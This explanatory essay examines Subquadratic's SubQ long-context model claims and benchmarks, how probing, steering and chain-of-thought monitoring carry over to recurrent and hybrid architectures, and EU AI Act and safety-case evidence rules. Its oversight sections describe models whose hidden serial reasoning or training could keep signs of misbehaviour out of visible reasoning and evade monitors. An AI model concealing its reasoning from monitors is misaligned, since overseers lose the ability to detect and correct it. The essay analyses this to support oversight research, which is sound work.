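On 5 May 2026 Subquadratic, a Miami start-up with $29 million in funding, announced a model that supposedly had no quadratic step. In *Introducing SubQ*, Dangel (2026), then the chief executive, called it the first language model on a "fully subquadratic architecture" and a ground-up redesign of attention. Dangel also claimed a research result at 12 million tokens and an attention layer 52 times faster than FlashAttention. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that developers would get access to the full 12-million-token window, but that the company would not release the model's parameters in the near term.

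Some of the numbers were reported carelessly. Dangel's post says computation fell by 63 percent, while Subquadratic's technical post, *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026), published the same day, says it fell 62.8-fold, or by 98.4 percent. The scores on MRCR, which tests whether a model can find several items spread through a long text, also varied. Dangel reported 83 for a research model and 65.9 for the production model, while the technical post compared a score of 86.2 with those of rival products.

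Researchers' more basic objection was that Subquadratic had not explained how its method selects which parts of the input to attend to. One engineer wrote that SubQ was either the biggest breakthrough since the Transformer or "AI Theranos", after the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* quotes a former OpenAI researcher who thought SubQ was "almost surely a sparse attention fine tune" of an existing open model. Will Depue, who also used to work at OpenAI, allowed that the company might have built something useful. But in The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI*, he says the public evidence doesn't show that the company has solved the quadratic bottleneck.

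### Testing the speed claim

Subquadratic hired Appen, a company that evaluates AI models. For the speed tests, Appen reviewed the key code and ran it side by side with FlashAttention-2 on Nvidia's B200 chip. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026), in *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel*, report that at a million tokens SubQ's attention took 381 milliseconds and FlashAttention-2 took 21.4 seconds, about 56 times as long.

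The measurement looks sound, but FlashAttention-2 dates from 2023. By Appen's count, it performed 9,095 trillion operations in those 21.4 seconds, or about 425 trillion per second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the B200's peak as 2,250 trillion per second, so the baseline ran at about 19 percent of peak. Subquadratic notes that FlashAttention-3 was no faster on this hardware. But FlashAttention-4 was written for it, and *AVO* (2026) called that kernel state of the art in March, two months before the launch. At its best reported speed, 71 percent of peak, FlashAttention-4 would need about 5.7 seconds, and SubQ would be about 15 times faster at a million tokens. At 128,000 tokens, where SubQ was 6.9 times faster than FlashAttention-2, it would be only about 1.9 times faster than FlashAttention-4.

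These figures are for a single attention layer reading a prompt. A whole model also has feedforward layers, which SubQ's method doesn't speed up. If attention takes 80 of every 100 seconds, making it 56 times faster cuts those 80 seconds to 1.4 and the total to 21.4, so the model runs 4.7 times faster. The gain is smaller against a faster baseline. FlashAttention-4 at its best would cut the 80 seconds to about 21 and the total to 41, and SubQ would be only 1.9 times faster than that.

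| Share of time spent on attention with FlashAttention-2 | Whole-model gain over FlashAttention-2 | Whole-model gain over FlashAttention-4 at its best |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 14.9 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 36 | 9.9 |

Attention's share of a Transformer's computation grows with the length of the text. In a 7-billion-parameter Transformer with 32 layers and hidden vectors of 4,096 entries, attention accounts for about 71 percent of the operations at 128,000 tokens and 95 percent at a million. With a slow attention kernel, its share of the time would be higher. The method therefore helps mainly on very long texts, which few customers send yet. Alex Whedon, who has since become Subquadratic's chief executive, says that companies typically limit themselves to 100,000 to 200,000 tokens (Dotson, 2026, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context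 reasoning to agents*).

### Is the selection really linear?

Subquadratic's most distinctive claim is that both choosing which tokens to read and reading them take time proportional to the length of the text. The index networks that DeepSeek and MiniMax use to choose tokens don't achieve this.

Appen's timings support the claim over the range it tested. Between 128,000 and a million tokens, SubQ's time per token rose by only about 2 percent. A selection step that compared every pair of tokens would normally make time per token rise steadily with input length, unless the step took extremely little compute.

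The company's own comparison with DeepSeek is much weaker evidence. Ramirez and colleagues put a DeepSeek layer at 9.70 quadrillion operations for a million tokens, with 9.13 quadrillion for the indexer and 0.57 quadrillion for attention. They put SubQ's layer at 0.57 quadrillion, the same as DeepSeek's attention alone, and the two figures match at every length they list. Their comparison therefore includes no operations for SubQ's selection step, which is the step in dispute.

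If the orthogonal vectors conjecture holds, no truly subquadratic method can accurately reproduce full attention on every input. SubQ could still work well on ordinary documents, but this limit makes it especially important to test for what the model misses.

In Appen's May tests, SubQ averaged 95.6 percent on RULER at 128,000 tokens. Dangel compared this with 94.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, but with 100 questions per task, the difference could be chance. SubQ found single needles every time, but scored 96, 83 and 68 percent on the three tasks with decoy needles. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh call this decline normal for all designs, but they did not test the same model with full attention, which would have shown how much of the decline came from the selection.

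### The June report and the borrowed model

In June, Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) confirmed sceptics' suspicion that the company had started from an existing open-weight model. Its researchers replaced that model's attention and continued training on roughly a trillion tokens. Such conversions are common, and it is useful to know that they can work, but this contradicts the impression that the model was built from scratch. It also changes how the benchmark scores should be interpreted. The new model scored 85.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but much of that knowledge may have come from the original model. Ramirez and colleagues compare the new model with other companies' products rather than with the original, so readers can't tell whether the new attention lowered its scores.

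Training on long texts improved retrieval most consistently, but they also acknowledge that they never applied the same training to a different architecture. Full attention or DeepSeek's method might have gained as much from it.

They also changed their minds about MRCR. In May the company presented its MRCR score as the clearest evidence that the model could use a long text. In June, Ramirez and colleagues reported that the versions with the best MRCR scores were not consistently the best at working with code, contracts and multiple documents, and that raising the score sometimes made them worse at those tasks. They now prefer RULER, on which the new model scored 99.1 percent at 128,000 tokens.

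The 12-million-token result comes from a smaller "nano" variant of SubQ. *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) reports that this variant found 49 of 50 needles at both 6 and 12 million tokens, although Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* (2026) reported that Appen had tested nothing beyond 2 million. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89 percent to nearly 100. The test was a simple search for a single needle, so it doesn't show that the model can reason over 12 million tokens.

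### Savant

Subquadratic released its first generally available model, Savant, on 2 December 2026. It accepts 4 million tokens, a third of the length announced in May. Whedon told Dotson that customers need time to get used to such long inputs before the company extends the window.

Subquadratic's product page, *SubQ Savant*, lists a RULER score of 92.6 at 4 million tokens, with no rival scores at that length. On a test of reasoning across several documents, it lists 84.5 for Savant, about the same as the 84.2 for OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 beats Savant by 71.0 to 66.4 on a software engineering test and by 64.8 to 52.2 on financial tasks. Savant costs $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $0.20 for Luna and $2.00 for Sonnet. These are the company's own figures, but outsiders can now buy access and check the scores.

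The page also claims that Savant needs about 575 times less computation per attention layer than "frontier models" at 4 million tokens. The calculation assumes that those models use full attention, which DeepSeek, MiniMax and Qwen have already replaced in some of their models.

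## Whether interpretability and oversight methods carry over

Researchers used Transformers to develop most methods for inspecting and controlling language models. Some widely used models are now hybrids or use sparse attention, so it matters whether those methods still work on these models. That depends on which part of a model each method uses.

Monitoring a model's visible reasoning requires only text, so it can work with any design that writes its reasoning out. Probing and steering use hidden vectors, which recurrent models also have. Probing trains a small classifier to read a property from these vectors, such as whether a statement is true. Steering adds a vector to them to change the model's behaviour. Only methods that inspect or cut individual attention weights require attention.

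Losing those last methods may matter less than it seems. Singh notes that the evidence for attention heads carrying out readable algorithms is strongest in small models, and that nobody has established how far it extends to the largest ones. Researchers have also interpreted recurrent networks before. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, cites 1990s work in which Giles and colleagues grouped a network's hidden vectors into a few states and described its decisions as moves between them.

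### Steering and probing recurrent models

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) compared Mamba with BTLM, a Transformer of similar size trained on the same text. It also compared a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model with Llama 2.

To test steering, they used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as agreeing to be modified. They averaged the hidden vectors for answers that showed a behaviour, subtracted the average for answers that didn't, and added a multiple of the difference while the model ran. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM. Steering hardly affected sycophancy or refusal in either model. Among the larger models, steering changed these two behaviours less in RWKV than in Llama 2, but its effects in RWKV were more consistent across layers.

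A recurrent model can also be steered through its state. Paulo and colleagues took the difference between RWKV's states after "Use French" and "Write in English" and added half of it to the state just before the reply. The model then wrote its story in French. Steering both the state and the hidden vectors worked only slightly better than steering just one of them.

Their probing experiment is more relevant to oversight. They fine-tuned models on eleven tasks to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly if it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes on easy questions mentioning Alice and tested them on hard questions mentioning Bob, to see whether a probe could find the right answer when the model's output was wrong. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best type of probe averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM.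 On one task it reached at least 0.97 in both models, and on two others it did little better than guessing.

Probing carried over to Mamba but remained unreliable. A detector meant to flag the Bob questions as unusual scored slightly higher on the Transformer (0.85) than on Mamba (0.82), but this gap is too small to show that either design is easier to probe.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) applies a newer tool, sparse autoencoders, to recurrent models. Sparse autoencoders break a hidden vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper found that a small subset of these features held most of the information relevant to a task.

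### Locating and editing facts in Mamba

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tested whether researchers can find where a recurrent model retrieves a fact. Their main method was activation patching, which copies a hidden vector from one run of a model into another. The model completes "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball", but with "soccer" if the subject is Pelé. They ran the Pelé version, copied in one hidden vector from the Jordan run and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" returned. If that probability is 0.8 for Jordan, 0.1 for Pelé and 0.45 after the patch, the effect is (0.45 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or 0.5.

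Across 400 facts, the effects in Mamba were strongest at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Transformers show the same pattern. But a Transformer's feedforward layers act mainly at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers, while Mamba has no component with such a specialised role.

A method developed for editing facts in Transformers also worked in Mamba. It adds a single outer product to a weight matrix, much as a linear recurrent layer writes to its state. For example, an edit might make the model say that Emmanuel Macron is president of England instead of France. Edits worked across a range of early and middle layers, usually held when the prompt was reworded, and mostly left related facts unchanged. They worked best in the matrix that produces each Mamba block's output. A successful edit doesn't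 prove that the fact was stored where the edit was made, because earlier work on Transformers found that the places identified by patching are not always the best ones to edit.

Attention knock-out carried over to Mamba only partly. In a Transformer, researchers can set the attention weight between two tokens to zero and see whether the answer changes. Mamba's convolution and state mix tokens together, so it is hard to remove one token's influence on just one later token. Sen Sharma and colleagues instead blocked a token's influence on all later tokens. They found a flow of information similar to a Transformer's but couldn't isolate the role of the final token.

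### Equal accuracy from different mechanisms

Models that behave alike can work differently inside. Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained small two-layer models on associative recall in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025). Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the model should answer 3. They replaced the first C with another token, so the model no longer answered correctly, then restored the original hidden vector at one position before the second layer.

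In the attention model, restoring the vector at the 3 brought the probability of the right answer back to 100 percent, and restoring it at the final C did almost nothing. This is attention's usual two-layer method, in which the first layer records each key at the position of its value. In Mamba, restoring the vector at the 3 brought the probability to 5 percent, and restoring it at the final C brought it to 90 percent, its original level. Mamba had completed the lookup within the first layer.

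Further patches inside that layer showed that Mamba's short convolution links each key to its value, and that Mamba uses the state only to retrieve the result. Without the convolution, Mamba failed the task. On a harder task, where keys and values need not be adjacent, Mamba without a convolution learned a two-layer method like attention's. A tool that looks for recall where a Transformer performs it could therefore miss the same ability in Mamba, or even in a slightly different version of Mamba.

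### Two kinds of memory in hybrids

Hybrids have both a key-value cache and a recurrent state, so investigators need to know what each contributes. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off attention heads in hybrids and found that retrieval disappeared and the recurrent layers did not compensate. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports a similar division in Qwen3.5, where attention contributes more to retrieval and the recurrent layers more to ordinary language modelling.

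*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested the two memories separately in small versions of Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1. After each model read a context, the researchers erased either its cache or its recurrent state, then asked a question.

| Task | Only the cache kept | Only the recurrent state kept |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving an exact item | 64–98% of normal accuracy | 0% |
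| Answering in the language the context requires | About 1% | 70–80% of normal accuracy |

After the instruction "Answer only in French", a model with only the cache could name French as the required language, but it replied in English. Erasing a memory puts the model in an unnatural condition, which might cause some of these failures. A further test therefore combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another, so that both memories were intact. In at least 99 percent of cases, the answer took its facts from the first context and its language from the second.

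This matters for safety because developers often control models through instructions at the start of the text. Afendulev and colleagues tested language and persona, not safety rules. But if safety rules work the same way, a tool that examines only attention could show that a model has access to a rule without detecting that the rule no longer affects its output.

The division is less strict in some other hybrids. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, gave twelve Transformers and hybrids stories such as "The ball belongs to Alice. Alice is in the garden" and asked where the ball was. Activation patching worked on all of them, and in every model an attention layer made the largest contribution to turning "Alice" into "garden". In Nvidia's Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95 percent of the total contribution, although only 4 of the 28 token-mixing layers use attention.

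They then changed the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer so that it placed Alice in the kitchen. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of "kitchen" by 1.3 to 2.7. The change usually didn't alter the answer, but it shows that these layers can look up a fact themselves. One of the four was a compressed version of a larger model, and the larger model showed no such effect. A finding about one hybrid therefore may not hold for another, even a closely related one.

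### Robustness to misleading inputs

Afendulev and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the two memories, the cache and the recurrent state, are vulnerable to different inputs. The models read a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream", and were then asked whether it contained "sleep". They correctly answered no when they had only the cache, but often answered yes when they had only the recurrent state. With only the recurrent state, they also mistook "sunlight" for a word on the list after reading "sunflower" and "moonlight", but they rarely made this mistake with unrelated words. The recurrent state seems to preserve the theme of a list and parts of its words better than the exact words.

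Attention also has weaknesses. The Transformer that Jelassi and colleagues trained to copy strings made more errors when a long sequence occurred twice. These results come from different models and tasks, and one result required erasing a memory, so they don't show which design is more robust overall. To find out, researchers would need to train the models on the same data and test them on the same altered inputs, including rewordings, near-matches and repeated passages. Average accuracy could hide the differences, because each design may fail on inputs that another handles well.

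### Does a manifold make a model easier to interpret?

Zhang argues that Grassmann layers should be easier to interpret than attention because they work on a manifold of fixed, finite dimension. For planes in a 32-dimensional space, that dimension is 2 × (32 − 2) = 60. Zhang reports no interpretability experiment.

Finite dimension is not enough to support the claim. A Transformer's hidden vector with 256 entries also lies in a finite-dimensional space, and nobody considers that an explanation of the model. Tracking every plane could also miss the information that determined the answer, because each layer's gate passes on some of the original hidden vector and a feedforward network then transforms the result.

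To support Zhang's claim, researchers would first have to show that the layer's Plücker coordinates predict what the model does on new texts better than an equal number of ordinary measurements do. They would then have to change the coordinates and show that the behaviour changes as predicted, and that random changes of the same size have less effect. Because the claim is comparative, they would also have to show that the same effort explains less about a matched attention model.

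The second step needs care because most sets of 496 numbers are not the coordinates of any plane. An arbitrary change could put the network in a state that never occurred in training, which would make any effect on its behaviour hard to interpret. Swapping in the coordinates of a plane from another text would avoid this.

Work on ordinary Transformers has come closer to meeting these requirements. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line along a curve in its hidden vectors, and that attention heads transform this curve to compute how close the line is to its end. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) looked for similar structure in three open Transformers. The average vectors for different bracket depths and table columns lay mostly along one direction, while indentation needed two or three directions.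 The sizes of numbers had no clear ordered structure.

Bassi and Tomar also took a token's position along the three main directions and replaced it with the position of a token that had a different value. This reduced the probes' accuracy at least 28 times as much as making the same replacement along random directions. However, the bracket-depth probes were right on only 53 to 57 percent of new examples, compared with at least 99 percent of training examples. Bassi and Tomar didn't test whether the replacement changed the models' outputs, so they haven't shown that the models use these directions.

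These studies show that researchers can find simple geometric structure in models with attention without building a manifold into the design. But they describe one quantity at a time, so they don't refute Zhang's view that attention is hard to describe simply as a whole.

### How much a model can compute without writing

Designs also differ in how much reasoning they can do without writing it out. In a standard Transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the model produces a token. A result from the last layer can return to the first only through the text the model writes. A long chain of dependent steps therefore has to appear at least partly in the visible reasoning.

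*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) turns this argument into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can perform between points that people can read, such as written tokens. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so adding eight numbers takes three steps: four sums at once, then two, then one. The paper's upper bounds on this depth are 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model examined and 11,662 for the largest.

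Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow more powerful operations and get 1,954 for the same small Gemma model. Depths are therefore comparable only if they follow the same rules. For a standard Transformer with L layers, hidden vectors of d entries and a text of S tokens, their approximate formula is

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

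with both logarithms rounded up. With 32 layers, 4,096 entries and 32,768 tokens, this gives 32 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 2,560. The table compares other designs of the same size.

| Design | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 2,560 |
| Transformer that runs all its layers four times per token | 10,240 |
| Mamba or DeltaNet | Moderately above the Transformer |
| Classical recurrent network | 390,000, ignoring constant factors |
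| Transformer with 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 2,560,000 |

Linear recurrence adds much less hidden serial computation than classical recurrence because its updates can be merged. A classical recurrent network must finish each token's update before starting the next, so its serial depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. The linear updates of Mamba and DeltaNet can be merged in pairs, and the results paired again, so 32,768 updates take only 15 rounds. DeltaNet's rounds are deeper than Mamba's because merging its updates requires multiplying matrices.

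Looping multiplies depth by the number of loops. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that ordinary scaling would increase depth by about 22 percent a year, so running every layer twice adds as much depth as three or four years of scaling. Some looped designs share a key-value cache between loops. This lets later loops pass results to earlier loops at the next token, so depth grows with the number of tokens.

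The measure has flaws. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a very high value mainly because its hyper-connections repeatedly rescale small tables of 16 numbers. The rescaling adds about 12,200 steps across 61 layers, but it has no learned parameters and could hardly contain hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues also count written tokens as readable if the model learned them from human text, even if later training makes its reasoning hard to follow. Depth limits how long a hidden calculation can be, but it doesn't measure whether the visible text is honest or clear.

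High depth doesn't always make a model opaque. DiffusionGemma refines many tokens in parallel and passes hidden vectors from one round to the next. Engels and colleagues (*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, 2026) conclude that the model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary visible reasoning, partly because its design pulls those vectors towards the vectors of actual tokens. They warn that this may not hold for models with other designs or models trained with more reinforcement learning.

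Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its visible reasoning than its predecessors. They say the cause is unclear but consider greater depth a possibility. Some reports suggest that the model uses looping, and OpenAI's chief scientist has said that its depth is less than twice that of GPT-4.

Sheffield and colleagues cite a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, *Loss of Oversight*, for the view that some architectural changes could make visible reasoning much less useful for monitoring. Training matters too. They note that leading models already seem to have fairly strong control over what they write in their reasoning, and that ordinary development puts some pressure on models to keep signs of misbehaviour out of it. They expect both to do much more harm in models that can reason at length out of sight. Better training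 may also let a model do more within the same number of layers, so its reasoning might not stay visible even if the architecture is unchanged.

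## What evidence safety-relevant use requires

When an oversight method fails on a new design, the consequences depend on what people use the model for. Someone may lose a few minutes if a model drops a detail from a meeting summary, but in a safety-relevant use, failure or misuse can cause serious harm.

The simplest case is a component whose failure can injure someone. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to risk, calls this a safety component. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that a component qualifies if its maker intends it to perform a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently therefore counts, even if its maker says it is meant to save energy, because a fault could produce carbon monoxide.

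The other case is a general model that can cause serious harm in many settings. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, single out help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, large cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. An effective replacement for attention can add to the danger. If it makes a model ten times cheaper to run on long texts, an attacker can process ten times as many of them on the same budget.

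### Safety cases

Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power write safety cases. A safety case consists of a claim that something is safe enough for a stated use, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For hospital software, the claim might be that the software misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous drug interactions in adults' records of up to 64,000 tokens. The evidence might be several thousand test results. The argument would have to include reasons to believe that the test records resemble the ones the hospital will process. The same results would not support a claim about children's records or about records of 200,000 tokens.

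Changing a model's architecture mainly weakens the safety argument based on earlier tests. Those results still hold for the old model, but they support a claim about the new one only if someone shows that the two behave alike in the relevant respects.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, sets out how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages. Developers have to justify the type of model they chose, test every safety requirement, and keep the final test data away from the development team. A 2023 NHS supplement, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, warns that a high-performing model can still be unsafe, because it can do very well on typical cases and miss rare conditions that its data barely cover. It also tells manufacturers and hospitals to agree on who manages each modification, but it does not specifically mention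 changes of architecture.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety and AI. It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and also uses assurance arguments.

### EU rules on design changes

The AI Act's most detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many safety components as well as systems for listed uses such as recruitment. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, these rules take effect in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By that update, standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards meant to help companies comply, which covers quality management.

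*Annex IV* of the Act lists the technical documentation that a high-risk system needs, including "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", the system architecture and signed test reports. Developers must also describe "the appropriateness of the performance metrics for the specific AI system". This last requirement matters most for a new architecture. A developer who offers perplexity as evidence would have to explain what it indicates about missed drug interactions.

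After a "substantial modification", *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the rules. *Recital 128* gives "change of operating system or software architecture" as an example of a change that may affect compliance. However, "software architecture" usually means how programs fit together, so it may not cover replacing attention layers inside a model. Recitals also only guide the interpretation of a law's articles.

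CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper written with input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, explains that a modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. The paper lists "architectural modifications" among the changes that can affect compliance, but official guidance was still being prepared when the paper appeared in June 2026. In one example, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system with a newer version. Whether that change is substantial depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update. Replacing attention therefore does not automatically require a new assessment.

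When a new assessment is necessary, EU product guidance lets the company keep test results for anything the change does not affect. Another of CERRE's examples shows how hard it is to judge what a change affects. A hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another, which uses that estimate, to raise the alarm if a patient deteriorates afterwards. An update makes the risk estimates more accurate but also shifts them, so the alarm system may perform worse although it has not changed. A new architecture could have the same effect on any software that uses the model's output.

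A company that builds its product on someone else's model should at least learn which design that model uses. Under *Annex XII*, the documentation that model providers give such companies must include "the architecture and number of parameters".

### When a new model counts as similar to an old one

Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice. Samwald and colleagues led the code's Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

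Under the code, a developer must complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model, but can reuse any parts of earlier assessments that still apply. In its report to the EU's AI Office, the developer describes the model's architecture and how it differs from those of its other models. The developer also explains why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail, which comes close to a safety case. The report should also cover novel architectures that substantially improve efficiency or capability, and any change that makes a model's visible reasoning less legible.

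Some obligations are lighter if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the developer need not give independent evaluators free access after release. To qualify, a model must meet three conditions for the risk in question. First, the developer must not foresee a materially different way for the harm to occur. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Third, there must be "no known differences in the model's characteristics such as relevant architectural details" that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk.

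The word "known" weakens this last condition, because often nobody has checked a new architecture for relevant differences. A developer who has never tested whether a monitoring probe works on a hybrid has no known difference to report. The code partly compensates by requiring a wide safety margin for uncertainty. A stricter rule would treat an untested change of architecture as relevant until the developer shows otherwise.

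The code also requires developers to write safety frameworks that set trigger points for lighter tests during development. Its examples of triggers are time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute at run time and what the model can access or do in its environment. Architecture is not among these examples, or among the listed grounds for updating a released model's report, such as further post-training or new tools. A new architecture can still trigger an update if it materially changes the model's abilities or undermines earlier tests. Developers may also add a trigger for architecture changes to their frameworks, though the code does not require it.

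### Replacing a Transformer in a drug-safety system

Suppose a hospital uses a Transformer that reads a patient's whole record and warns the doctor if a new prescription would interact dangerously with a drug the patient already takes. The vendor wants to replace it with a hybrid in which three quarters of the layers are recurrent, because the hybrid is cheaper to run on long records.

One patient's record is 60,000 tokens long. A letter from 2019 says that the patient has started warfarin, which prevents blood clots. A note from 2022 replaces it with apixaban, and a letter from 2024 says that the patient is "back on the previous anticoagulant". The doctor now prescribes metronidazole, an antibiotic that can cause serious bleeding by strengthening warfarin's effect. To give a warning, the model must follow two drug changes and retrieve "warfarin" from the oldest letter. The theorems and small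 tests suggest that a hybrid may be better at following changes, but that having fewer attention layers could make chained lookups harder. These results don't show how often this system will fail.

| Claim to be shown | Test | Old evidence that no longer applies |
|---|---|---|
| The system finds a drug that the record mentions only once | Real records with the mention moved to different places, at every length in use | Recall scores of the Transformer |
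| It identifies the drugs the patient takes now | Records with many starts, stops and switches, some described indirectly | The Transformer's error rate on medication changes |
| It distinguishes drugs with similar names | Otherwise identical records that mention hydralazine or hydroxyzine | The list of names the Transformer confused |
| It follows its safety rules after reading a long record | The same case with short and long records between the rules and the question | Earlier tests of instructions on long texts |
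| It works as installed | The full set of tests on the hospital's hardware and settings | Results from the old model's software |
| Staff can check its warnings | Trials in which pharmacists judge correct and incorrect warnings | Displays based on attention weights; alarm thresholds for probes |
| It misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous interactions, with a tolerable number of false alarms | Thousands of independent dangerous cases, plus ordinary records | The Transformer's count of misses and false alarms |

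Several of these tests target known weaknesses of hybrids or their recurrent layers. Afendulev and colleagues found that recurrent states lost exact wording, which could be dangerous with drug names. A state that controls whether the model follows instructions could also lose a safety rule in a long record. Olmo Hybrid's scores depended on a software setting, so test results from the vendor's own machines may not hold for the installed product.

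The last claim has to include false alarms because software could catch every drug interaction by flagging every prescription, and doctors would soon ignore it. The NHS supplement says that manufacturers should justify the balance between sensitivity (the share of dangerous cases the system flags) and specificity (the share of harmless cases it does not flag) for each clinical use.

Some of the old safety case remains useful. The list of hazards and the table of known interactions do not depend on the architecture. The vendor can also reuse the test records if nobody has tuned the hybrid on them. Evidence about how doctors respond to warnings is less certain to apply, because they may respond differently if warnings become more frequent or less accurate.

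Before switching, the hospital can run the hybrid silently alongside the Transformer and have pharmacists review every case where the two disagree. This finds differences efficiently, but it can't reveal interactions that both models miss.

### How many tests are enough?

A system that misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous interactions has a 0.999ⁿ chance of getting n independent cases right. For 1,000 cases, that is 37 percent, so a perfect score would not be surprising. The chance falls to 5 percent at 2,995 cases, so about 3,000 independent, representative trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence.

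In general, n trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n. A perfect score on 100 questions, the number per task in Appen's tests of SubQ, supports only a failure rate below about 3 percent. Supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. Any failures raise the number of trials needed. With one miss, the hospital would need a total of about 4,700 cases to support a rate below 1 in 1,000, and with two, about 6,300.

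Test cases can easily fail to be independent. A vendor could produce 3,000 cases by rewording 30 patient records 100 times each. If the model handles all versions of a record in the same way, there are effectively only 30 trials, which support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 10 percent.

The test also needs enough dangerous cases of the kind the claim covers. If only 1 record in 50 contains a dangerous interaction, 3,000 randomly chosen records contain about 60. Finding all 60 supports a miss rate below about 5 percent. If only 150 of 3,000 dangerous cases involve very long records, perfect results support a miss rate below about 2 percent for that group. To make the 1-in-1,000 claim about very long records, where a hybrid is most likely to differ from a Transformer, the hospital would need 3,000 dangerous cases involving such records.

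An average can't replace these counts. Suppose a model never misses an interaction in short records but misses 10 percent in long ones, which make up 5 percent of cases. Its overall accuracy is 99.5 percent. A public benchmark is even less informative, because its questions come from a different population and an error about trivia counts as much as an error about a dangerous drug.

Results from smaller models aren't enough either. MiniMax's hybrids showed deficits in multi-hop reasoning only at a larger scale, and the warfarin record requires that kind of reasoning. The vendor can use small-scale results to decide which failures to look for, but the failure rate has to be measured on the model the hospital will install.

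A language model alone may well miss more than 1 in 1,000 interactions. The hospital could add a conventional program that checks the coded list of prescriptions. If the model misses 1 interaction in 50 and the program misses 1 in 20 of those, the two together miss 1 in 1,000. The program's miss rate must be measured on interactions that the model missed, because the two may share a weakness. For example, if the model overlooks a drug that appears only in an old letter, the program will miss it too, because the drug isn't on the coded list.

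For a general model that people might misuse, even 3,000 successful refusals would be little evidence that it can resist an attacker, who chooses the inputs and can keep trying. If each attempt to get dangerous help has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Evidence for this use has to come from people who try to defeat the safeguards on a model with the new architecture.

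### Do these demands entrench the Transformer?

Collecting thousands of dangerous cases is expensive, and a company that keeps its Transformer may not have to do it. Critics can therefore object that strict evidence requirements protect the older design. Evidence for the Transformer's safety is also incomplete, since the model has trouble tracking changes and the methods for overseeing it are unreliable. Delaying a safer system can lead to deaths. If the hospital's Transformer misses 4 interactions in 1,000 and the hybrid misses 2, a limit of 1 in 1,000 that applied only to new designs would keep the worse system in use.

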